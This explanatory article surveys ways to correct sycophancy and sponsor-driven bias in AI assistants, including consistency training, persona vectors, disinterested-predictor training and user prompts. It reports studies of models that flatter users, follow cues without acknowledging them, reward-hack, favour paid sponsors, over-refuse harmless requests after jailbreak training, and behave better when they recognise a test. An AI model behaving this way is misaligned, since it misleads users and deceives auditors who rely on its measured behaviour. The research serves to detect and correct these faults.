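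The side effects were larger when Irpan and colleagues trained Gemini to resist jailbreaks, which are prompts that disguise a harmful request. On one test, the share of jailbreaks that succeeded fell from 67.8% to 2.9%. But Gemini also answered fewer harmless requests that resembled harmful ones, with the share answered on one set falling from 98.1% to 73.1%. The researchers expect that adding examples of harmless requests to the training data would reduce this side effect.

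The method also assumes that the model behaves well when the cue is absent. If ChatGPT already favours brand B when asked a plain question about mattresses, consistency training will teach it to favour brand B more reliably.

*Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (Africa and Mani, 2026) shows how this can go wrong. Africa and Mani tested seven kinds of consistency training on 108 models they had deliberately trained to misbehave. The training usually reduced reward hacking, but sycophancy fell in only 12% to 42% of runs, depending on the method. Five of the methods reward other sorts of agreement, such as between an answer and the model's own revision of it, so the finding does not directly contradict the Google results. However, Irpan and colleagues used the other two. The starting model probably matters a good deal, and Africa and Mani's models had already learned to confirm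 users' sums.

A model can also learn to follow a cue without mentioning it. The answer to a question without a cue doesn't mention one, so training the model to reproduce that answer word for word discourages it from mentioning cues. *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* (Imran, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) reports this effect in two open models. When a cue still changed their answers, the trained models acknowledged it much less often than before training.

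Their alternative rewards only the rate at which the model follows the cue. It samples 128 answers to each version of a question and gives each answer to the version with the cue

reward = −(p₁ − p₀) × (T − p₁).

Here p₁ is the share of answers that choose the suggested option when the cue is present, p₀ is the share that choose it without the cue, and T is 1 if this answer chooses it and 0 if not. If p₁ is 40% and p₀ is 5%, an answer that follows the cue gets a reward of −0.35 × 0.6 = −0.21, and one that doesn't gets +0.14. The rewards are proportional to the gap between p₁ and p₀, which is also what a paired test measures, so they shrink to zero as the gap closes.

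The new method reduced cue-following at least as well as the standard one on kinds of cue that were not used in training, and it did not significantly reduce acknowledgement of those cues. However, it made one of the models less likely to acknowledge the kind of cue that was used in training. It needed 64 examples, compared with about 2,000 for the standard method, but much more computation per example.

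### Shifting a model's activations

A developer who doesn't want to retrain a model can adjust its activations while it answers. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains the usual technique, called a persona vector. The developer records the model's activations while it displays a trait such as sycophancy and again while it doesn't, and subtracts one average from the other:

v = average activations with the trait − average activations without it.

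The software then replaces the activations h at one layer with h + αv. A negative α suppresses the trait and a positive one strengthens it. As with consistency training, the developer must be able to describe the fault but doesn't need to know its source.

A vector can reduce a fault even if it was not made from examples of that fault. Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues (2026), in *Playing Devil's Advocate*, used vectors that other researchers had made by having models play roles such as a skeptic or a judge. Gemma 2 27B originally sided with the user's stated opinion on 59.7% of questions about philosophy. The skeptic vector lowered this rate by 9.6 percentage points, and a vector built specifically against sycophancy lowered it by 8.9. On a second model, Qwen 3 32B, random vectors also reduced agreement, so some of the benefit there may come from disturbing the model in any way.

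A model that agrees less with everybody may also agree less with people who are right. *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (Buchan, 2026) tested this by giving a small Llama model both sides of each topic, for example that the Earth is flat and that it is round. On matters of taste, such as cats versus dogs, the model had tended to agree with whatever the user said. Steering cut that agreement by 89%, but it also cut agreement with true statements by 14%. Kelkar and colleagues found no such harm when they tested Qwen on 16 factual claims. But even 16 correct answers out of 16 are compatible with an error rate of about 17%, so the two results may not conflict.

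Pushing too hard breaks the model. One strongly steered version of Qwen repeated "the truth that is the truth" over and over.

Developers can also apply the vector during training and then remove it. Because the vector already supplies the trait, training should change the weights less to produce it. In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) tried this while training three models on data that encouraged sycophancy or made-up facts. Without the vector, the models' scores for the unwanted trait reached 89% to 100%. With it, sycophancy ended at 28% in one model, 60% in another and 76% in the third.

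The training also unintentionally changed how well the models refused harmful requests. The vector for made-up facts left that fault at 70% or more in every model, but it made the models much better at refusing. In one model, the success rate of attacks fell from 91.2% to 6.3%. The sycophancy vector had smaller, mixed effects, and in one model it raised the success rate from 8.2% to 11.9%. Each figure comes from a single run, but a developer who checked only sycophancy and general knowledge would have missed these changes.

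### Training without a stake in the outcome

Consistency training and persona vectors both address faults that a developer can describe. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes a training method that would reduce a model's incentive to start steering people. Developers now commonly reward answers for their effect on the people who rate them, and the thumbs-up signal in GPT-4o did so directly. Under the paper's consequence-invariant objective, developers may train a model on a fixed body of data, but may never reward or select it because of what happens after people receive its answers.

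The model can still predict consequences. It could estimate the chance that a firm mattress will ease someone's back pain, or that an answer will lead to a sale, but training would not reward it for causing the sale.

Bengio and colleagues want to train a predictor that estimates how likely statements are to be true. To keep it from imitating the people who wrote its data, their design stores most text as a record of who claimed what. A glowing review becomes "this magazine wrote that brand B is best", and the predictor has to estimate separately whether brand B is best. Ordinary software around the predictor would hold back any answer that the predictor rated too likely to cause harm.

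Their safety argument leads to the bound

P(training produces a dangerous predictor) ≤ C × R.

R is the largest share of dangerous predictors among those with about the same training loss, and C is the most that training could multiply that share. If R were one in a million and C were 100, the risk would be at most one in 10,000. The researchers argue that R is tiny because the harms they have in mind would require many coordinated errors, and that C is small because nothing in training encourages those harms.

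This reasoning applies better to catastrophes than to mattress recommendations, since a slight preference for brand B takes no coordination. The guarantee also doesn't cover honest mistakes, misuse, data that someone selected to steer the results, or the surrounding software, where an operator could still insert a sponsor's instruction. The step that turns raw text into records of claims has requirements but no finished algorithm yet. The narrower rule against training on sales or approval does carry over to commercial assistants, and it would have excluded the thumbs-up signal from GPT-4o's update.

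### Changing the form of the answer

The easiest remedy is to change the user's question. In *Just Ask for a Table* (May 2026), Maier and colleagues returned to the experiment in which an assistant recommends either a sponsored flight or one at about half the price. They left the sponsor's instruction in the system prompt and added a request of at most thirty tokens to the user's message. The table gives the share of answers that recommended the sponsored flight.

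| Request added by the user | Ten open models | Two OpenAI models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.9% | 53.0% |
| Act as my independent travel adviser | 20.1% | 16.5% |
| Ignore any instruction to favour sponsors | 3.7% | 1.5% |
| Choose the cheapest flight at an acceptable time | 2.4% | 6.5% |
| Put all the flights in a neutral table, then choose the cheapest acceptable one | 1.0% | 0% |

Asking for a table reduced sponsored recommendations about 47-fold in the open models. With that request, the OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, made none in 200 trials, so their true rate is probably below 1.5%. The reduction remained large when the researchers used other models to classify the answers. Across classifiers, the open models' rate ranged from 47% to 71% originally and from 1.0% to 1.9% with the table.

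The table may matter less than the paper's title suggests. The request that worked best also told the assistant to pick the cheapest acceptable flight, and in the open models that instruction worked nearly as well without a table. The user had in effect supplied the standard for a right answer. Supplying one is easy when two flights make the same journey and one costs twice as much. It would be harder with mattresses, where the cheapest may be the worst and a biased assistant could choose which brands and features to put in the table.

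Still, a user who doesn't know whether a sponsor is involved can make this request. It also worked much better than "Sponsored" labels did in the book experiment, although the two studies measured different things. Maier and colleagues also tested an operator's instruction, telling GPT-4o in the system prompt to act only in the customer's interest. That lowered its rate from 45% to 26%, while the user's request for a table lowered it to zero. An operator that wanted to stop the favouritism would delete the sponsor's instruction instead.

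The requests don't solve the problem of harmful products. In the payday-lender experiment, the open models promoted the lenders in 958 of 1,000 trials, almost as often as the two OpenAI models. The researchers didn't test the table here, and it would probably not help much, because a neutral comparison of payday lenders still leads to a payday loan. Someone who needs money today also can't easily shop around. Maier and colleagues conclude that only safety training can deal with this case, but an operator could also refuse such lenders as sponsors.

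### How these corrections fail

All of these remedies depend on somebody measuring the affected behavior. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, but it noticed the problem within days because the flattery was blatant. If the same update had raised brand B's share of recommendations from 30% to 35%, there would probably have been no outcry and no rollback.

A correction may also work only when the assistant recognises that it is being tested. Suppose an assistant recognises 80% of an auditor's questions as a test, and recommends brand B 30% of the time on those and 60% of the time otherwise. The auditor will measure 36% and may declare the problem nearly solved, while ordinary users still get brand B 60% of the time. Sycophancy may make this more likely, since *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) reports that models trained to be more sycophantic seemed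 better at noticing signs of a test. An auditor can reduce the risk by using real people's questions and accounts. The risk is also one of the best reasons to keep looking for the source, because a few hundred sponsored examples in the training data are evidence of a problem even if the assistant behaves well when tested.

Disagreement over the right answer is harder to resolve. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* notes that with 500 million weekly users "a single default can't capture every preference". The 30% target for brand B might come from its market share, from expert reviews or from last year's model, and brand B might really be the best mattress for most people. Srivastav and colleagues make a similar point about manipulation in general. The line between helpful persuasion and covert steering depends on the user, the subject and the earlier conversation, so filters and training both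 lack a clear target. People who can't agree on brand B's proper share may still agree that it shouldn't depend on whether brand B has paid. But an auditor can test that only by naming a suspected source, which means looking for sources again.

A source that remains active can also undo or distort the correction later. Suppose planted reviews have raised brand B from 30% to 60%, and the operator, unaware of them, adjusts the model to bring it back to 30%. If the reviews then disappear from the web, the adjustment remains, and brand B drops to about 11% (assuming the two effects add up on the log-odds scale). If the people behind the reviews start promoting brand C instead, the adjustment won't stop them. The operator therefore has to keep measuring for as long as the source might be active, which may take more work than finding it.

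### Who can apply which remedy

| Remedy | User | Operator | Regulator with the necessary powers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undo recent changes | Choose an older model, if the product offers one | Restore an earlier version | Require notice of changes and a working earlier version |
| Switch off a layer | Turn off memory or search, or pay to avoid advertisements | Disable or redesign any layer for everyone | Require an off switch |
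| Train or steer the model | Not possible in a closed product | Possible with the weights or a training service | Require test results from before and after, including for side effects |
| Change the form of the answer | Ask for a comparison and state what matters | Make comparisons the default | Require prices and sponsorship to appear in them |

A user's remedies are quick, but they protect only that user, and only if the user thinks of them. An operator can protect all its users, but if it rents its model from another company, it may be unable to retrain the model or restore an old version.

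Regulators may gain the most from not having to find the source. Where the law allows it, a regulator could set a limit on a measured result, for example by requiring that a customer's apparent wealth change the average price of the recommended mattress by no more than 2%. The regulator then wouldn't have to catch individual manipulative answers, which detectors do unreliably. The operator could choose how to meet the limit, but could not use ignorance of the cause as an excuse for missing it. The regulator should write the test questions itself and keep some of them secret, or the operator may correct only the answers it expects to be tested on.
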